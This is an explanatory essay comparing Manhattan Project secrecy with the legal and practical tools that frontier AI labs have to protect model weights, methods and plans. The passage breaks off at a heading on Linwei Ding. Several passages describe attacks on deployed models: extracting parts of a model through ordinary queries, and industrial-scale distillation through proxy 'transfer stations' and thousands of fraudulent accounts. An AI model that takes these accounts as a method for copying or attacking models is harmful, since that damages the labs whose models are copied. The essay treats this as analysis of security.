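# Wartime secrecy powers that private frontier AI labs lack

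## What made wartime secrecy quick, and what must an AI lab keep secret?

The Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, was one of the largest secrets any government has tried to keep. Its leaders could use the powers of a state at war to protect it. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also hold information that foreign governments and rivals want. They guard it with employment contracts, their own security staff and trade secret law, which protects valuable business information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

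People in Washington and Silicon Valley now call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", as Tschirhart and Stockton noted in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could automate all intellectual work.) They usually have the original project's money and urgency in mind. Its secrecy is harder to copy because much of it depended on things a company cannot do.

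### The project in outline

Civilian scientists ran the early research on uranium. In early 1942 they decided to hand the work to the Army, partly because they thought the Army could best enforce wartime secrecy, according to the US National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. That March, President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who led civilian war research, for "absolute secrecy". The historian Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read the phrase as an instruction to hide even the fact that a secret project existed. Colonel James Marshall began organizing the Army's side, the Manhattan District, in June. General Leslie Groves took overall command in mid-September, under a Military Policy Committee, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

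The Manhattan Project had three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, also called the Clinton Engineer Works, enriched uranium. Hanford in Washington state made plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to trace the workforce's growth from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was high (about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month), so he estimates that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. His graph shows at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos. Most workers elsewhere knew only about the work at their own site, and generally did not know what their plant was making.

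Some of the secrecy rules worked at once because the Army built on existing ones. Since June 1940, the civilian uranium committee had followed rules modelled on those of the Army and Navy. Sensitive papers had to be classified, every employee needed a security clearance (an official finding that a person may receive secret information), and nobody was to learn more than the task required. Marshall added a security section soon after he arrived, and an intelligence section followed in February 1943. In late June, the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to keep quiet about atomic energy. Tagg (2013), in *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*, describes the next step, the project's own counterintelligence unit, with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents.

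In February 1944 security became a full division in the district engineer's office. By about then, most staff had accepted the limits on what they could know, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. The Army had usable rules from the first day, but its security organization took about twenty months to finish. Even the finished organization did not stop all leaks. The project's agents handled more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching the wrong people, according to the official tally in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, and Soviet spies got into Los Alamos.

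Twenty months is fast for an organization of that size, and two circumstances helped a good deal. First, Groves could draw on the Army, which already had intelligence officers in every region and a pool of trained agents, and on the FBI, which already had files. Second, nearly everyone on the project joined after it had become secret. Every worker, whether scientist or builder, signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum. A lab that tightens its rules today has to impose them on people who took the job under looser ones.

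### Six wartime conditions

Six conditions did most of the work:

1. Military command let one officer, Groves, settle arguments about security by giving an order, across laboratories, factories and contractors alike.
2. The Espionage Act, a 1917 law against passing national defense information to people not entitled to it, gave security officers a threat to attach to a reprimand.
3. Classification, the government's formal decision that information is secret, let the Army fix who could see what, and so made compartmentalization possible: each person got only what his or her own task required.
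4. The draft, meaning compulsory military service, helped the project hold on to key staff through deferments, and allowed the Army to put suspects in uniform and post them somewhere harmless.
5. Isolation took the most sensitive work out of the universities, which officials thought too porous, and put it behind a fence where censors read the mail.
6. Patriotic consent made most of the staff willing to put up with all this.

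The items on this list were not equally important. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the security officers who wrote the project's own history gave patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front as the main reasons for keeping quiet, and that they usually let employees caught talking off with a warning. This is some evidence that consent mattered more than punishment, but it is not conclusive, because a warning carries more weight when the alternative is prison. Officials also had little else to appeal to, since they could hardly explain why the secret mattered when they would not say what it was.

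### An AI lab in the same terms

The US government was the Manhattan Project's sole owner, funder and customer. A frontier lab looks quite different, and Anthropic is the easiest one to describe because it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Business partners hold most of another class of stock, which has almost no voting rights.

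Anthropic's partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in it, supply it with computing and compete with it, and nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces, as Fried reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic also rents computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX, for payments that may reach $3.1 billion a month, under a deal that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million a year or more.

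OpenAI is in a similar position. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), it announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Japanese group SoftBank, and reported more than 9 million paying business users. It also has offices abroad. Its UK arm averaged 110 staff in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). The Dublin office is to grow to 350 staff, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). People who cost that much have other job offers, and a US rule about who may work where does not automatically apply to them in London or Dublin.

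During the war, Manhattan District security officers checked the stock registration statements that contractors sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in case they revealed something secret. Anthropic has now published the same kind of statement, roughly 300 pages long, because a company cannot sell stock to the American public without one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages on risks.

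### What there is to steal

"The secret" of an AI lab is really several things, and they get out in different ways.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, so whoever copies them has the model. The files can run to terabytes, far too much to memorize, but anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them, whether a hacker, a bribed employee, or someone who tampered with the hardware before it arrived. The lab still has its files after a theft and may not notice. Tschirhart and Stockton add a method with no wartime equivalent, in which researchers extracted whole chunks of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries, as any customer might.

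They put distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, under the same heading, as a partial reconstruction of the weights. That seems a little imprecise, because the copier ends up with different weights but similar abilities, which may be all the copier wanted. Distillation is also hard to stop while the product is on sale. Fried writes that Anthropic told investors that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that some outside experts think much of that came from distillation.

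Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. A researcher can take one to a new employer in memory, write it on half a page, or mention it in conversation. Sella Nevo, who led a study by the research organization RAND on how to secure model weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most work in the labs would not need direct access to a frontier model's full weights. A lab could therefore restrict access to the weights without disrupting most of its staff's work. But the people who use a method have to know it. Groves could keep a machine operator at Oak Ridge ignorant of what the machine was for, but it is difficult to see how a lab could do the same with the engineer who is improving the training code.

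A lab must also keep secret what its unreleased models can do. Even a rumour can help a rival, because learning that something is possible shows it where to spend money, even if it doesn't know how the thing works. Outsiders can also work out a secret for themselves. In early 1945, a group of Indian scientists visiting the United States alarmed project security by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. According to Wellerstein, they said they had deduced that it existed, as any technically trained person might. Early testers, boastful staff and a sudden silence in a lab's published research can all reveal a capability.

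The last kind of secret is the lab's plans, such as release dates, research priorities, and how much computing it means to buy. Plans leak through the people a lab must deal with. The Army had its plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could guess the purpose. A company with $637 billion of computing commitments has trouble hiding its purchases this way, and if it wants public investors, it has to disclose the figure.

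A power that protects one of these secrets may do nothing for another. Armed guards and a computer cut off from the internet make weights much harder to steal, but they don't stop employees from leaving with what they remember. A ban on joining a competitor addresses that risk but does nothing to prevent hacking. Censorship could keep capabilities and plans out of the newspapers, but the most worrying foreign intelligence services don't depend on newspapers for their information.

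### Why a lab might be in a hurry

The argument against labs building up their secrecy slowly, as ordinary companies do, starts from AI that does AI research. According to the prospectus that Nolan quotes, Anthropic's own models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and thinks the company is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

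If that happens, a theft does far more damage than it used to. A thief who copies a model that can do research gets not just a product, as today, but something closer to the research department, and can set it to work on the next model. The lab's lead may also grow much faster than before. A company that has spent years letting in customers, contractors and academic visitors could want something like wartime secrecy within months. The Army took about twenty months to achieve that, with the whole state behind it. Tschirhart and Stockton point out that a standard government background check on a single employee can take months or even years.

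How seriously to take this depends on which statements one relies on. Anthropic also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Lawyers write risk factors to cover every bad outcome they can think of, so that one shows what the company considers possible but is little evidence of when it might happen. The statement that models already do a growing part of the research carries more weight because it describes the present, in a document where a false statement could bring lawsuits.

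Hurry also weakens secrecy. Groves wrote later that every decision on security, including whom to clear, had to give way to finishing the bomb. He hired people a cautious security officer would have turned down. A lab that believes it is in a race will face the same pressure to put speed ahead of security.

### Four questions for each power

The same four questions can be put to command, the Espionage Act, classification, the draft, isolation and consent:

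1. Who held the power?
2. What did they do with it in practice, which was often less than the law allowed?
3. What is the nearest thing a private lab has?
4. Who could supply the rest?

The fourth question has no single answer, because the powers differ in kind. Only a state can draft a person, prosecute a crime or run a censorship office, and a company cannot buy these powers or write them into a contract.

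A state can confer other powers on a contractor, and the US government did so on a huge scale in the 1940s. The 125,310 people at the peak were contractors' employees. The chemical company Du Pont took on Hanford. Army regulations made the managers and staff of private firms responsible for the secrets they handled, and government inspectors checked how they stored their documents. A wholly private firm could therefore work inside the system of clearances and classified papers. Today's labs have no such arrangement with the government covering their main work.

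Such an arrangement needs a willing government, and Anthropic's case suggests that nobody should assume the government will be willing. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by announcing that he had told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court panel upheld that designation in September, Nolan reports, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

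Secrecy powers cannot compel consent. Groves could order a physicist to stop talking to a colleague in the next building, but he could not make him believe that the work was worth it. In 1943 he seldom had to persuade anyone, because the country was at war and Germany was perhaps ahead.

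## Who could give orders, and whom must a company please?

Groves also didn't need to persuade people because so few stood above him. The Military Policy Committee, which made the final decisions on the project, consisted of Groves, another general, an admiral, Bush and the Harvard president James Conant, according to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, a history of Los Alamos. A scientist who disliked a security rule could complain to his laboratory's director, who could take the complaint to Groves, but beyond Groves there was almost nobody to appeal to who knew what the project was for.

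### One officer's authority

Control of the project began with its funding. In 1942 Bush arranged for the Army's Corps of Engineers to take over process development, engineering design, buying materials and choosing sites. These jobs accounted for about $54 million, roughly 60% of the budget proposed for 1943, according to Atomic Archive. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, and most of the members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists "black" budgets (spending whose purpose the government hides) and telling Congress as little as possible among the practices that the project pioneered or refined. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who ran an inquiry into waste in war contracts, asked about the Hanford plant. The Secretary of War asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. War Department leaders briefed a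 handful of senior members of Congress in 1944.

Groves also imposed compartmentalization by order, so he did not have to convince physicists in Chicago that knowing less about Los Alamos would help the work. Some physicists complained that the restrictions slowed them down. They may have been right, but the project was run only once, so there is no direct way to test this.

He made the rules, had his own investigators to check that people obeyed them, and could move anyone who didn't. The Army assigned the project two captains from its Counter Intelligence Corps, Horace Calvert and Robert McLeod, in February 1943, according to Tagg's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (2016). A detachment followed in December and took on every aspect of the project's security, according to Stewart's *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)* (2023). Besides the leak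 cases, its agents handled more than 1,000 "general subversive" investigations, according to the official count that FAS quotes.

### The scientists who would not be officers

The Army first planned to go further and run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists serving as Army officers. The security advantage was that an officer cannot resign because he dislikes an assignment and can face a court-martial for disobeying an order.

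Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected that research would suffer under military discipline, and they got a compromise. Groves and Conant (1943), in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, set out the director's duties that February. Oppenheimer would run all the scientific work under Groves and Conant, and would answer for "the maintenance of secrecy by the civilian personnel under his control". The staff would stay civilian during the early research and become officers when the second stage began, no earlier than January 1, 1944.

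When Bacher came to head the experimental physics division, he submitted a resignation that would take effect the moment the laboratory became military, Atomic Archive reports. The date for that change passed, and the Army left the scientists as civilians. Rabi never moved to Los Alamos, but he advised the laboratory as a consultant.

A few irreplaceable scientists got their way against a general during the war. It helped that they objected before joining, when the Army could still lose them. Bacher refused a uniform, but he accepted the fence, the censored mail and the rule against talking. Groves lost some legal power over the scientists but kept nearly all of the secrecy. The leading researchers at an AI lab are about as hard to replace as Bacher was, and they keep their leverage after joining because they can threaten to leave at any time.

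### Why contractors went along

Groves could not give orders to Du Pont's board as he could to a colonel. The project's leaders doubted whether the engineering firm Stone and Webster could handle the plutonium separation plant, so they asked Du Pont to take it on. Du Pont agreed on October 3, 1942, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and later built and ran the full plant at Hanford.

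The terms gave Du Pont little reason to resist secrecy. The government paid its costs and protected it against losses, which mattered a great deal because nobody had ever built such a plant. Du Pont took a fee of one dollar and gave up the patents, partly to avoid being accused of profiting from war, as it had been after the First World War. The government was its only customer for plutonium, so Du Pont had no need to advertise or to give demonstrations to other buyers. Its share price also didn't depend on telling investors how well the reactors worked.

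Du Pont could therefore keep the secret with almost no harm to its business. Today's AI labs lose sales with nearly everything they hide, and this difference may be bigger than any in the criminal law.

### The people a lab has to please

Within the company, a lab's management has powers roughly like Groves's. It can dismiss people, give each team access only to the files it needs, and sue a former employee who takes trade secrets. But the harshest penalty it can impose on its own authority is dismissal, which is a weak threat to the people it most wants to control because they have other job offers.

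A lab mostly has to ask outsiders to cooperate because it can't order them to. At Anthropic, investors are perhaps the easiest outsiders to refuse, since the founders will have the votes to ignore a stockholder who wants more disclosure, but the company still needs to raise money. The British defence think tank RUSI notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that labs are under pressure to show shareholders results every quarter, and labs can't easily get credit for results they keep secret.

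Suppliers are a more awkward problem. Groves's plants belonged to the government, but a lab rents much of its computing from cloud companies, some of which sell competing models. Those companies' employees maintain the machines that hold the lab's model weights. The lab can write security terms into the contract and ask for audits. If the supplier breaks the terms, the lab can sue or leave, but it may not be able to find that much computing elsewhere.

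Regulators can compel AI labs to hand over information. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

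A wartime security officer would have locked away a document like a file on safety incidents, because it may record how somebody got past a model's safeguards. The FTC has to keep most of what it collects confidential, so a subpoena usually wouldn't make the file public, but the company would no longer decide who reads it. The Secretary of War could ask Truman to stop investigating because of a secret he would not explain, but a company can't do that with the FTC.

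### Selling a model gives some of it away

Customers create the problem with no wartime parallel at all. It goes like this:

1. A lab spends a great deal on training a model and has to sell access to get the money back.
2. The customer never receives the weights. He sends questions, often through an API (a connection that lets his software query the model automatically), and receives answers.
3. Each answer is a small sample of what the model can do. Someone who asks enough well-chosen questions ends up with a large collection of worked examples.
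4. He then trains his own model to give the same answers. This is distillation. He needs neither the lab's weights nor its methods, and he saves part of the cost of the research.
5. Better models give better examples, so the release that earns the lab the most is also the one most worth copying.

Nobody could order a few grams of plutonium from Hanford and work backwards.

A lab can't treat distillation as an offence in itself. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. The same batch of questions could come from a doctoral student or a competitor.

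That month, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a much more specific accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these firms had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, across millions of exchanges. They called distillation the core of the firms' strategy for developing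 AI, and said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

The firms reach the models through what the agencies call "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that hide where a request comes from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a lab blocks one route, their software switches to another.

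*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, reports Anthropic's own counts. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to Alibaba, over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Alibaba traffic ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy honest customer might also send. Since no single account needs to look odd, the lab has to spot the pattern across thousands of them.

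The counts are a company's allegations against its competitors. The agencies' advisory is very detailed, but some of the details conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek did the distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models it copied from. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, or "R1 and V3" is loose shorthand for later versions. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies allege that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but not that it directed the distillation. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations, and none of the six firms answered requests for comment.

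It seems fairly clear that Chinese firms distil American models on a large scale, but much less clear how much of their progress comes from it. SCSP itself warns that benchmark scores cannot separate copying from the firms' own engineering.

The agencies advised labs to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect someone is copying their models. The Next Web objects to the last measure because every false alarm gives an honest customer worse answers without their knowledge. That could lose business for a company that depends on its customers' trust.

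### Holding a model back

The surest way for a company to stop customers copying its model is to have very few customers. Anthropic limited access to a model in April 2026, though mainly for a different reason. In its tests, the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found security flaws in all operating systems and all browsers, so Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 20 organizations, and later to 150, including banks and software and communications companies, according to Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*. The organizations were meant to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

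This has several advantages as a security measure. Anthropic knew who every user organization was, so nobody could get in with 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic could also do it without a law or a general's orders. It is probably the closest a private lab has come to compartmentalizing access to a finished product.

This is still far from the secrecy Groves imposed. *Fortune* reported the model's existence at the end of March, before Anthropic had said anything in public. Anthropic then described what the model could do, partly to warn the people who would have to defend against such models, whereas Groves had tried to hide that his project existed. RUSI notes that some observers thought the whole episode was a publicity stunt. Anthropic also cannot dismiss any of the many people who work at the 150 organizations.

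The restriction also didn't last. On June 9 Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to a successor, Mythos 5, and released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to ordinary customers. Three days later, an export directive from the Commerce Department interrupted access to both. Forrest expects other developers to match the Mythos models soon. Once they do, a lab that withholds its model loses sales without preventing anyone from getting the same capability.

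Giving people outside the lab access to a model also exposes it to copying through its answers, which could hardly happen before they could ask it questions. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot copied from several models, including Fable 5, and took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of Kimi K3's score came from Claude.

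### A customer that could not give orders

Unlike Du Pont, which ran a government plant on the government's terms, Anthropic sold the government a product on its own terms. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and loosened its usual terms for national security work. But it kept the two bans that started the dispute, on autonomous killing and on domestic mass surveillance.

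In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

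A soldier may refuse an unlawful order but not a lawful one, and Hegseth was asking only for lawful uses. Anthropic could refuse, and the immediate consequence was the loss of a customer. The $200 million involved is a substantial sum, but the company earns far more from its other customers.

The designation was meant to do more than end one contract, since it also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The department relied on two separate laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), and the two cases have had opposite results. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

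The other designation rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to disrupt it or deny its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held on September 25 that this definition covers a supplier that openly limits its own product.

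Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on incidents in which Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the bans covered a military operation then under way abroad, though Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas replied that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour with each new version and that the department can't keep using old ones for ever. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that motive made no difference. He also rejected its free speech claim, because the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

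Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deception and subversion, not the honest enforcement of terms the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage, although the majority has a point that a military can't easily rely on a tool whose maker may change what it will do.

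Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may, for now, keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

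Even if the designation survives, it only lets the government exclude a supplier, which is a poor tool for getting a lab to keep secrets. The Pentagon punished the refusal but did not get its terms. It also gave up much of its leverage as a customer, which it could have used to ask for better security in return for money. Compulsion under a law such as the Defense Production Act would be different.

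The threat may work better on other companies. RUSI describes OpenAI and Google as largely quiet during the dispute and seeking their own deals with the national security establishment. But employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, so a lab's management may still have to answer to its own staff if it accepts the Pentagon's terms.

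## Can a company make leaking a crime?

A lab's employees can lose their jobs if they leak its secrets. The Manhattan Project's staff could also go to prison under the Espionage Act, a 1917 wartime law that is still in force. No company can write a prison term into a contract, but a separate federal law has made it a crime to steal a company's trade secrets since 1996. The cases of two engineers, one from Google and one from OpenAI, show roughly how much that law helps an AI lab.

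### What the Espionage Act forbids

The Act first became notorious for its use against speech. A count that Galison (2010) quotes in *Secrecy in Three Acts* puts convictions in its first two years at 877, many of them for things people had said about the war. The parts that deal with secrets are now sections 793 and 794 of the federal criminal code. They contain five main offences:

- **Gathering.** A person obtains or copies national defense information with "intent or reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.
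- **Passing on or keeping.** A person who has such information wilfully gives it to someone "not entitled to receive it", or wilfully fails to hand it back.
- **Gross negligence.** A person entrusted with it carelessly lets someone remove, lose or steal it.
- **Spying.** A person passes it to a foreign government or its agent, again with intent or reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.
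- **Wartime spying.** In time of war, a person collects, publishes or communicates military information, intending it to reach the enemy.

To convict someone of passing on a document, the prosecutor has to prove that he did so wilfully. If he passed on information by word of mouth, the prosecutor must also prove that he had reason to believe it could hurt the United States or help a foreign nation. This extra requirement would apply to an AI researcher who describes a training method over dinner, but not to one who hands over a copy of the model weights file.

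In 1917 the lesser offences carried up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and handing secrets to the enemy in wartime could carry the death penalty, as Galison describes. Today any offence under section 793 carries up to ten years, and spying under section 794 carries up to life. In peacetime a court can impose the death penalty for spying only in narrow circumstances, such as when it led to the death of an American agent or directly concerned nuclear weapons. Those limits don't apply to the wartime offence.

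Congress never defined "national defense information" precisely, so the courts had to define it. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a Soviet agent had paid a civilian employee of naval intelligence in California for the contents of reports, mostly on Japanese activities in the United States. The agent argued that the Espionage Act covered only the kinds of places and things it listed, such as ships and forts. The Supreme Court disagreed, calling national defense "a generic concept of broad connotations" that includes the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". It left juries to decide whether a particular document qualified. The justices also rejected the objection that this was too vague, because a conviction required proof that the defendant had acted in bad faith.

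*United States v. Heine* (1945) limited what information the espionage law covers. Edmund Heine had sent Volkswagen in Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers and conversations with people in the trade. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the espionage conviction because the material was "lawfully accessible to anyone" willing to collect it, and the armed forces had never thought it necessary to withhold it. Later courts turned this into a requirement that the information be "closely held", which is hard to apply when the holder is a company.

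### A warning more than a punishment

The Manhattan Project's security officers mostly used this law as a warning when they reprimanded someone. According to the project's own history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, they investigated leaks and, from September 1943, also took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified papers. Some more serious indiscretions led to punishment.

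Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South alarmed project officials by preaching that tiny amounts of uranium-235 held devastating energy and that the power of God was infinitely greater. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. A prosecutor would have found it very hard to prove that the preachers had reason to believe they were helping Germany.

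A trial would also have revealed sensitive information. To convict a machinist for talking about uranium, the government would have had to persuade a jury, possibly in front of reporters, that uranium mattered to the national defense. A private warning avoided that problem and left each employee to imagine being prosecuted. The threat was easy to make, and the project didn't have to test it in court. It did little to deter the Soviet spies, who had presumably already accepted the risk.

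### What a lab can use instead

Breaking a confidentiality contract is not in itself a crime. The lab can dismiss an employee who leaks, sue him for damages, or ask a judge to order him to stop. The contract binds only the person who signed it, not a journalist or rival who hears the secret. It can still help indirectly in a criminal case, because it is good evidence that the lab took the reasonable steps that trade-secret protection requires.

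Trade-secret law covers even people who have no contract with the company. Under a 2016 federal statute, a company can sue anyone who acquires a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. It can get damages and court orders, and in extreme cases a judge can have the material seized before the other side is told. The law allows people to work out the secret independently or to take apart a product they obtained lawfully.

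Suing the recipient is difficult in practice. Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that former xAI employees had taken. A federal judge dismissed the suit for good in June 2026, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Even after rewriting its complaint, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. When a researcher remembers a method from a previous job, the new employer may never need to ask where it came from.

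The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 brought in the criminal penalties. It has two main offences, both of which cover attempts and conspiracies as well as completed thefts:

- **Section 1831, economic espionage.** The defendant knowingly takes, copies, receives or possesses a trade secret without permission, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agent. The benefit need not be economic.
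- **Section 1832, theft of trade secrets.** The defendant takes the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that the owner will suffer. No foreign government need be involved.

Here is how the tools compare.

| Tool | What someone has to prove | Who decides to bring the case | Maximum for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | National defense information, plus the required intent, wilfulness or gross negligence | Justice Department | 10 years |
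| Espionage Act, section 794 | Delivery to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe it would injure the US or help a foreign nation | Justice Department | Life, or death in some cases |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | A trade secret, and intent or knowledge that a foreign government would benefit | Justice Department | 15 years and $5 million |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | A trade secret, intent to benefit someone else economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner would suffer | Justice Department | 10 years and $250,000 |
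| Civil trade-secret suit | A trade secret that someone wrongly acquired, used or disclosed | The company | Damages and court orders |
| Confidentiality contract | A valid promise and a breach | The company | Damages and court orders |

Ordinary trade-secret theft and mishandling defence information both carry a maximum sentence of ten years, but the two laws cover different kinds of leak. An AI researcher who boasts at a party about what an unreleased model can do has probably broken his contract, but section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 doesn't apply because he wasn't trying to make money for anybody. Leaving a laptop on a train isn't a crime under that Act either. Manhattan Project agents who caught somebody boasting could warn him about the Espionage Act, while a lab can only warn an employee that he may lose his job and shares.

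A company also can't start a prosecution. It can report a theft, hand over its logs and offer witnesses, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, and which ones. Department rules require local prosecutors to get approval from senior officials in Washington before charging economic espionage. The government's priorities may have little to do with how much the theft hurt the company. In the Google case, the judge said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

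A trial also risks exposing the secret. Judges in trade-secret cases can seal documents and restrict who sees them, and the owner can explain to the judge, under seal, why something should stay confidential. But the defendant has a right to dispute that the information was secret and valuable, so his lawyers and experts have to see it. Prosecutors can avoid some of this disclosure by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, because then they don't have to prove that the information was a trade secret. In espionage cases, a 1980 law lets the judge substitute summaries for classified papers, but it would not help with unclassified model weights.

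### Linwei Ding

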